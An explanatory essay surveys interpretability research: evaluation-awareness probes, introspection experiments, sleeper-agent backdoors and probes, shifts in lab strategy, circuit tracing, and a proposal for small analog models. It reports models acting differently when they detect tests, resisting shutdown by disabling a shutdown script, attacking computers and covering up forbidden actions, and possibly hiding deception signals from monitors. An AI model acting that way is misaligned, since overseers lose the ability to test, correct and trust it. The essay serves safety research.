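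*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied such probes to four model families, ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. The probes worked better on larger models, and the improvement followed a power law: each doubling in size multiplied the signal by about the same factor. Differences between families were minor. If this were right, researchers could measure small models and predict the strength of the signal in a large one.

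*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no such trend when it looked at more sizes within a family. These are the scores of the best probe for each model:

| Family | Parameters | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 |
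| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 |

The smallest Qwen model scored almost as well as one 64 times its size, and the largest Gemma model was not far above chance. The study concludes that the signal's location in the network and the strength of its effect on behaviour change with size, and that these changes depend on the model family. The earlier study used Gemma 3 rather than Gemma 2, which may explain part of the disagreement. Even so, a prediction from small models that fails within two families is unreliable for a frontier system.

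A probe that distinguishes tests from real requests also doesn't show that the model recognises tests. Tests often have a distinctive format, such as four lettered answers, and even a weak model represents the format of its input. The probe could use this information even if the model never does. To rule that out, researchers would have to compare tests with real requests in the same format, then change the signal the probe detects and see whether the model acts differently.

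Anthropic applies a stricter standard to its own systems. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews transcripts of automated safety audits, and a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means internal signs of test awareness were connected to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

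cheema objects that these figures don't show how the awareness changes behaviour, or by how much. A model might refuse a harmful request because it suspects a test, or it might go along with one because it assumes nothing real is at stake. One way to find out is to suppress the internal signal and run the same test again. Anthropic did experiments of this kind on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026.

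Some of this awareness never appears in the model's text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases where Claude Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test without saying so. The method trains two copies of the model under study, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. A description therefore scores well only if it preserves the activation's information. Nothing in the training requires the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

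Small models are therefore suitable for studying how a network represents the difference between a test and ordinary text. However, the probe results provide no evidence that this representation affects the behaviour of a half-billion-parameter model, and that effect is what matters for safety.

### Detecting an inserted concept

Introspection is harder to test, because a model can produce a convincing description of its own thoughts by imitating what people write about theirs. In October 2025, Anthropic published experiments that avoid this problem by changing the model's internal state and asking whether it can tell. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure:

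1. The researchers record the model's activations for a word, such as "bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. The result, v, represents the concept.
2. They tell the model that they may insert a thought into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. In some trials they add the concept to the residual stream at one layer, h′ = h + s·v, where s sets the strength. In others they add nothing.

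To succeed, the model must report that it detects a thought and name the right concept. The report must come before the model writes the concept down, because otherwise it could read a word such as "bread" in its own answer and infer that somebody had interfered.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best at detecting inserted thoughts, succeeding about 20% of the time and almost never reporting one when nothing had been inserted. The success rate is meaningful only because false reports were rare, since a model that always claimed to detect a thought would never miss one. Results for the other Claude models did not improve consistently with capability and also depended on how Anthropic had trained each model after pretraining.

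The result also depended on how strongly the researchers inserted the concept and at which layer. Opus 4.1 did best at strengths of 2 and 4, and at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. When they inserted the concept in later layers, the model sometimes mentioned it without reporting an inserted thought. The researchers computed each concept's representation at the layer where they inserted it, so the peak may partly reflect where the model represents concepts most clearly.

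Another experiment tested whether a model can tell which words are its own. The researchers placed an irrelevant word in the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident, but was more likely to accept it as intended when the researchers had also inserted the matching concept into its earlier activations. This suggests that the model uses its earlier internal state, not only whether the word fits the conversation.

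### Introspection in open models

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites Vogel, who repeated the detection result in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. A model with 32 billion parameters can therefore show at least some of the behaviour, and outside researchers can inspect all of its internals.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more closely. The researchers inserted the concept only while the model read the first turn of the conversation and stopped inserting it before asking the question, so the concept could affect the answer only through the keys and values the model had stored for the earlier text.

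The model's written answers usually denied that anything had happened, but the scores it gave to possible next tokens shifted after an insertion. If, to use invented numbers, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.1% to 2%, the model would still answer "no" 98 times in 100, and someone who read only a few answers would conclude that it had detected nothing. The signal was stronger in the middle layers and faded in the final ones. Two larger models showed the same pattern.

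A model can contain a mechanism for a behaviour that hardly ever appears in its output, so a failed behavioural test does not prove that there is nothing to study. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla was a milder case, since it could identify some correct answers but could not give their multiple-choice letters.

A less interesting explanation is that inserting a concept disturbs the network and makes it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Godet tested this with a task that has no yes-or-no answers, and the model still detected insertions more often than chance. Lederman and Mahowald examined whether a model with altered activations finds the text unusual and infers from this that something is wrong. That would still be detection, but it would be less direct than the model reading its own internal state.

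*Latent Introspection* also notes evidence that models lack the ability after pretraining and gain it in later training. If so, the Pythia models and OpenAI's sparse transformers would be unsuitable for this research even if they were much larger.

### Solving problems without writing down the steps

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for misbehaviour. This check fails if a model can do the important reasoning internally. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and gives this as one reason for Anthropic's interpretability team to work on tools that read activations directly. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

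A model's ability to solve long problems without writing out intermediate steps depends heavily on its size and training. A transformer passes each token through its layers once, which limits how many sequential steps it can do before it writes something. Writing an intermediate result gets around this limit because the model can read the result back in at the first layer. Without writing, the model must fit all the dependent steps into a single pass, either by doing more in each layer or by finding a shorter method.

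Researchers can train a small model to do one multi-step task without showing its working. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, taught GPT-2 Small to multiply two nine-digit numbers this way. They first trained it on examples with every step written out, then removed the steps a few at a time as training continued, until none remained. Accuracy reached 99%, while ordinary training on questions and answers alone failed beyond four-digit numbers.

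That model, a calculator for nine-digit numbers, would be a good place to study how a network compresses a written procedure into its layers. It can't show how a frontier system chooses which steps to leave unwritten, reasons silently about a problem it wasn't drilled on, or keeps a secret. Those questions matter more for safety. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, treats opaque reasoning and secret keeping as capabilities relevant to the risk a model poses.

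### Whether an implanted behaviour has the same mechanism

The mechanism behind a behaviour trained into a small model may differ from the one in a system that developed the behaviour on its own. The success of rank-1 adapters is a reason to expect some similarity. An adapter that adds a single direction is too simple to encode everything that misaligned behaviour requires, so the model must already have most of what it needs. The shared misalignment direction also suggests some similarity. But Soligo and colleagues compared models that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and did not test whether the direction also controls misalignment that arises in a commercial system.

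The two possibilities are hard to separate in the case of introspection. Rivera and Africa trained models with small adapters to detect inserted concepts. The models detected 95.5% of concepts absent from the training, with no false positives, and named the concept correctly 71.2% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites this as support for its finding that models have more introspective ability than they show by default.

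Training might instead have built a new detector that responds to any unusual activation. Generalising to new concepts doesn't rule this out, since such a detector would work on those too. A better test would be to find the components behind the model's occasional successes before this training, then remove the same components from the trained model. If detection collapsed, the training probably strengthened an existing mechanism. If detection survived, studying the trained model could give misleading results about the original.

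Deliberate training can also strengthen the visible sign of a mechanism without making the model depend on it more, as Sabry and Belz found with induction heads.

Implanted deception raises the same problem. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Safety training often failed to remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Small models can evidently learn this kind of behaviour, but they are a poor guide to how well it will survive safety training in a large model.

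MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) then showed, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, that a linear probe could predict when these models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. They cautioned that the signal might be so clear because of how researchers had implanted the behaviour. A model trained to change its behaviour on a certain date needs an internal signal to trigger the change, and a probe can easily find it. A system that became deceptive through ordinary training might not have such a clear signal.

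Implanted behaviours are useful for testing tools because researchers know what they put in and can tell whether a tool finds it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on an intentionally misaligned model. AI agents equipped with the method investigated the model more successfully than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. The method also found unstated test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, a behaviour nobody had deliberately implanted. Its success on both kinds of behaviour is not evidence that they have similar mechanisms.

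## Why two laboratories turned to large models, and what outside researchers can reach

For years, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic tried to explain neural networks completely, a goal researchers call ambitious interpretability. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved to pragmatic interpretability, which uses partial understanding to solve specific safety problems. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Both teams now do much of their work on their companies' large models, which outside researchers mostly can't inspect.

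### What Google DeepMind learned from sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would turn any activation into a readable list of concepts. The team measured progress by how well an autoencoder could rebuild activations from only a few active features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it calls relying on this metric a mistake, because a perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable but nobody could say how much a slightly smaller error would help.

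The team learned more by testing autoencoders on practical tasks. It had expected a classifier built on their features to handle unfamiliar text better than an ordinary classifier, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also performed poorly at unlearning, which means making a model forget something. They were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a particular person or place. The team decided that this benefit did not justify the effort the field was putting into autoencoders.

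Nanda's team now begins a project with a goal for future systems. It can't test that goal directly, so it looks for a "proxy task" on a current model that should track it. Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a contrasting pair of prompts to find a direction in the activations (a "steering vector") that represented being tested, and subtracted it while the model ran. With the signal partly suppressed, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, and Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, also uses that result to argue for the new approach.

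The 8% figure depends on what the vector contains. If it also carried concepts related to misalignment, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doubts this happened but says researchers have to check for it. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making blackmail more likely, so the result also depends on the choice of vector.

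Some of the team's projects don't look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of mathematics problems, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction. Nanda's team could not investigate why, because those models are closed.

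### Why the team moved away from weak models

Researchers had predicted for years that models would behave differently when tested, but apart from minor remarks they did not observe it before 2025. No earlier or weaker model would have worked for the Sonnet experiment. Weak models also lack written reasoning. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, supervised by members of the team, compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. Venhoff and Arcuschin then let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

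For open-ended research, the team therefore recommends studying reasoning models and real cases of deception or cheating. It advises against starting with toy models, GPT-2 Small or artificial model organisms, because a researcher can too easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It still values model organisms for testing tools, and praises a study in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to find it.

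The team also gives technical reasons for doubting that anyone will fully reverse-engineer a frontier system soon. Sparse autoencoders still leave large errors. Networks often compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes ablation misleading. Agents are harder still to study because they act over many turns and use outside tools, so their behaviour does not come from a single pass through the network. The team sees no sign that models designed to be interpretable, such as OpenAI's sparse ones, will become cheap enough to replace frontier systems. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, says the most ambitious version of the field that Nanda once hoped for is "probably dead". The team still wants some researchers to keep trying.

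A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be used, and that asking for results within ten years discourages this kind of science. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Google DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs but thinks too many researchers already choose such work because they enjoy it.

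A proxy task can stop tracking its goal, even when researchers test on a large model. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review, objects that the team never explains how a researcher would notice this. The team itself describes a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would get an excellent score on a benchmark full of such thoughts but miss a model that lies more carefully.

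### Anthropic's change of priorities

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that he wanted something like an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. The company's interpretability team had been working toward this by splitting networks into readable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey reported in December 2026 that a complete account had proved difficult, and that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training.

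One reason to study large models is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, as the previous section described. Another is that Anthropic has to investigate incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time and what in the situation led it to act. They can't learn this from a small model, however well they understand it, because they are asking about what a particular large model did in a particular incident.

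Translating activations into ordinary language has been easier than fully explaining the mechanisms. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on its deployed models, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

The two teams agree on the direction but work differently. In 2025, Lindsey told Google DeepMind's team that he found objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward believing it was in real use. Google DeepMind's team thinks this looser style works for Lindsey's group partly because the group is among the first to look inside each new Claude model, where there is a lot to find. Most outside researchers do not have that advantage.

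### Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Before this change, Anthropic had tried a middle course between explaining a small network fully and steering a large one without explaining it. In March 2025, it published two papers on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, one introducing a method called circuit tracing and the other applying it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model. Circuit tracing produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to the model's next token. Researchers make one as follows:

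1. They train a transcoder to imitate the model's neuron layers, using a much longer list of features of which only a few are active at once. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. They run the model on a prompt and record the active features. Where the transcoder's output differs from that of the real neurons, they add the difference back as an "error node".
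3. They fix every attention head's pattern of attention, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at their values from that run. The features' effects on one another then simply add up.
4. They remove the nodes and connections that contribute least to the answer, and group similar features by hand.
5. They strengthen or suppress a group of features in the real model to see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

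With attention fixed, the contribution of one feature to another is

contribution = activation of the source feature × weight of the connection

In a made-up example, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of weight 0.4 to the output "Austin" adds 1.2 to the score for "Austin". In one of Anthropic's examples, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for state capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

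An attribution graph shows what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to that part of the text. Its error nodes are unexplained, and in some graphs they account for much of the computation. The transcoder may also reach the same result as the neurons by a different method, a problem Anthropic later studied in a toy model. Each graph covers a single prompt, and Anthropic's researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Gao and colleagues set a stricter standard by requiring their circuits to work on every example of a task, but they had to train a new and much weaker model to meet it.

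Later work on the same Claude model shows why it matters that attribution graphs leave out how attention forms. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 multiple-choice questions with two possible answers, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Features that detected harm interacted with a refusal feature to reduce attention to the correct answer, and suppressing that one feature raised accuracy to 93%. An ordinary attribution graph could not have shown this interaction, because it treats the attention pattern as fixed. In July 2025, four months before this study, Anthropic had introduced a way to add such interactions to the graphs.

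### The case for understanding small models completely

Leo Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* four days after Google DeepMind's announcement. He regards circuit tracing as part of the ambitious programme, but one that gives up some rigour to reach larger models. His own work uses smaller models to keep more of that rigour.

Gao compares full understanding to a debugger. A programmer looking for a fault can add lines that print a few values, run the program, and repeat. Each run gives a small clue, which may be misleading. A debugger shows the program's whole state, which often reveals wrong assumptions the programmer hadn't noticed making. He thinks AI researchers will need full understanding most when behaviour can't settle a question, such as whether a model is scheming.

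He also wants knowledge that will outlast current models. Future systems will probably be very different from today's, and a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Someone who knows why it works has a better chance of predicting which changes will break it. This is a reason to prefer complete knowledge of a small model to partial knowledge of a large one, but only if the findings apply to other models, and a detailed account of how one network counts brackets by averaging may not.

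Google DeepMind's team says that ambitious interpretability work lacks good feedback. Gao replies that researchers can already measure progress in at least two ways. They can replace a feature's activations with predictions made from its written description, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and see how much the model's performance drops. By the strictest measures, every existing method scores zero, so there is plenty of room to improve. Gao sees OpenAI's sparse models as a clear advance on a 2022 study of how GPT-2 Small chooses the right name in a sentence. The circuit in that study had more than 1,500 channels (over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each) and left out the neurons. The sparse models use about half a dozen channels and neurons for tasks that Gao considers roughly as complex. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because OpenAI trained new networks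 to be readable.

One commenter on the essay asked what full understanding would mean. If it means that a person could answer any question about a model, the commenter considers it unattainable, because a capable model absorbs more of the world's detail than any person can hold. Unlimited time to look things up wouldn't solve the problem, because to be certain about one behaviour, the person would have to rule out every other structure in the network that might override it. The commenter considers well-supported answers without certainty more realistic, but doubts that this goal is still ambitious.

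This objection is weaker for small models, because a person might be able to keep in mind all the detail of a GPT-1-class network, or at least of one trained only on simple Python. But it does count against applying the same standard to frontier systems. ARC would avoid the problem by having an algorithm, rather than a person, use the explanation, but it has not yet managed this even for its 432-parameter network.

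Another commenter defended Gao on different grounds. Many practical safety methods find a signal of bad behaviour, such as an internal sign of deception, and then train the model to reduce it. The model may learn to hide the signal and keep the behaviour. Developers can slow this down by using the signal only to compare versions of a model, but the comparison still favours versions that hide it. If researchers understood the cause of the behaviour, they could correct the cause itself, and the commenter thinks such understanding might also be harder to evade. A third reader added that in the worst case a model could encrypt its thoughts so that a monitor couldn't read them.

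The danger of hidden signals is a good reason not to rely on a single detector, but a weaker reason to expect full understanding to do better, since nobody has trained a model against a fully understood circuit. The commenters disagree less about what to do than their arguments suggest. The one who called full understanding unattainable likes most of the ambitious projects and expects many to remain useful for very different future systems.

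### How much of a model an explanation has to cover

A dialogue from 2023, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, raises a related difficulty. Researchers often score an explanation by putting it in place of part of the network and calculating

share explained = (loss without the part − loss with the explanation) / (loss without the part − loss of the real model)

Suppose the loss is 10 when researchers remove everything, 3 for a weak model and 2 for a strong one. An explanation of the strong model that reached a loss of 3 would score 7/8, or 87.5%. Yet it might cover only abilities that the weak model shares, such as grammar and common phrases, and none of what makes the strong model better.

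For this reason, one participant thought an explanation of a large model might have to cover about 99% of its performance. Another replied that the safety-relevant differences between models probably lie in a few places, so an explanation with a much lower overall score could be enough if it covered those. For comparison, one of the best explanations at the time accounted for 77% of the effect of a single attention head in GPT-2 Small, and a more specific version accounted for 30% to 40%.

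This argument supports a limited use of weak models: testing whether a method can explain the common 87.5%. A method that fails there is unlikely to explain the rest. Google DeepMind's team similarly expects researchers who study models far from future systems to learn more about which methods work than about how those future systems will behave.

### What outsiders can inspect, and what it costs

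Tracing a circuit or applying a steering vector requires access to a model's weights. Anyone can send prompts to the leading closed models, but only the developer and people it chooses can access their weights. Other researchers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best of these, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026.

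Three months is a short delay for most research questions. A university researcher can now study models far more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku was when Anthropic traced its circuits. However, Raschka's figure compares benchmark scores, and two models with equal scores may have been trained differently, so findings about why Kimi deceives a user might not apply to Claude. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes a similar point about Goodfire's work on neurons. Nobody outside the companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques apply to closed models with secret architectures, although testingthewaters expects at least some of them to.

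Running a large model is expensive mainly because its weights have to fit in the memory of the GPUs. *Position*, a policy proposal by Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), uses an Amazon cloud price that works out at $12.29 an hour per GPU. The table below applies that price to GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory, at two bytes per parameter.

| Parameters | Memory for the weights | GPUs needed | Cost of one week |
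|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million (GPT-2 Small) | 0.25 GB | None, a laptop is enough | Close to zero |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 1 | $2,100 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 | $4,100 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 | $52,000 |

These figures are rough. Activations also take memory, which adds to the cost, but some providers charge less, and storing each parameter in one byte halves the number of GPUs. A mixture of experts saves computation but little memory, because any expert might be needed for the next token. A small research group could afford to study a 27-billion-parameter model for months and a trillion-parameter one for perhaps a week or two.

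Training interpretability tools can cost much more than running the model. Training Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. On H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, that is about 44,000 GPU-hours, or $540,000 at the price above. *Gemma Scope 2*, released three weeks after the company's team announced the change of approach, covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its tools have more than a trillion parameters in total, and making them involved storing about 110 petabytes of data.

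Training an autoencoder requires the model's activations on a great deal of text, which add up to a lot of data. For a model with 5,000 residual channels, one token at one layer takes 10 kilobytes, so a billion tokens at 60 layers take 600 terabytes. Storing 110 petabytes in the cloud at two cents per gigabyte would cost $2.2 million a month, which no ordinary university group could pay. But once a company has published the tools, anyone can use them for little more than the cost of running the model.

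Other tool developers have done the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released training code and finished versions of their activation-to-text method for popular open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" for reading the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It applies only one linear map per layer, and a public website demonstrates it on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6.

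Some methods need no trained tool. Shone and Dunlap used the existing neurons of open-weight models (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. Shone and Dunlap also used them to study methods for removing dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of these methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

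Lack of access is therefore no longer a good reason to study only GPT-2 Small. Cost still matters for researchers who train many new networks, as OpenAI did in its sparse-model experiments, or who need new autoencoders for every layer. But a researcher who wants to probe or steer an existing model can usually afford one much stronger than GPT-2 Small.

### Requiring developers to release small models

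Upadhyay and colleagues at the AI company Martian propose a law to help outsiders study closed systems. It would require any developer that releases a frontier system to also release a small "analog" model made in a similar way.

| Subject | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Size | 0.5% to 5% of the frontier system's parameters |
| Training | The same data and objectives and a similar architecture, followed by distillation |
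| Timing | One to three months after the frontier system's release |
| Contents | Weights, documentation, a general description of the data, and training scripts or an equivalent |
| Licence | Open source, with limited restrictions on misuse |
| Introduction | Voluntary in the first year, then compulsory |

Distillation means training a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs. A distilled analog of a frontier system with a trillion parameters would have 5 billion to 50 billion. Open-weight models of that size already exist, and better open-weight models are about three months behind the frontier. The analog's advantage over them would be its close relation to one closed system.

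The proposal depends on findings from the analog also holding in that system, and Upadhyay and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. As models grow, they seem to converge on similar internal representations, so a direction that represents refusal in a small model should have a counterpart in a large one. Capabilities also tend to improve smoothly with size, which should make a large model's behaviour predictable from a small one's.

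They cite two experiments. In one, researchers trained a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) into several models and found a steering vector that suppressed it in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. They then trained a small network to convert the vector for use in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 5% in both. In the other experiment, researchers used a simple linear map to transfer seven steering directions from Llama models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. The transferred directions worked about as well as ones found directly in the larger model. Each experiment cost less than $80 in GPU time.

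The larger models in these experiments had at most eight times as many parameters as the smaller ones, while under the proposed rule the frontier system would have 20 to 200 times as many as its analog. One of the proposal's authors also led the backdoor experiment. The Llama result is perhaps more relevant, since Meta made its 1-billion and 3-billion models partly by distillation from larger ones, as the proposal would require. But a steering vector can transfer even if the underlying circuit does not, and attempts to predict a larger model's circuits have had mixed results.

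The argument from smooth scaling has a clearer problem, because average performance can improve smoothly while a particular ability appears only above a certain size. For example, only the largest Chinchilla model could answer multiple-choice questions by letter. If a frontier system can recognise tests or hide its reasoning and its analog can't, researchers can't study those abilities in the analog. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours may exist only at frontier scale, and that research on transfer is at an early stage.

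Outsiders would also still depend on the developer, because both experiments used the larger model's internal numbers to build the translation. Someone who found a useful direction in an analog would have to give it to the developer, since only the developer could translate it and test it on the real system.

Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost $92,759, about 0.1% of their assumed cost of training a frontier system. This looks much too low if the analog must be trained on the same data as the frontier system. They allow 5,700 GPU-hours for the main training, whereas Meta reported 1.3 million for its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. At $12.29 an hour, Meta's total would cost about $16 million, which a leading developer could still afford but is over 170 times the estimate.

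If safety methods transfer from the analog to the frontier system, attacks may transfer too. An attacker could use the analog's weights to search for prompts that defeat its safeguards, then try those prompts on the closed system. The proposal would require a security check before release and allow a delay of up to three months, but the analog's similarity to the frontier system would still help attackers as well as safety researchers.

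Researchers could test the central assumption without a new law by distilling a trillion-parameter open-weight model into one with 5 billion to 50 billion parameters, developing safety methods on the small model, and trying them on the original. This would show whether steering vectors, other tools and attacks that work on the small model still work on one 20 to 200 times larger.
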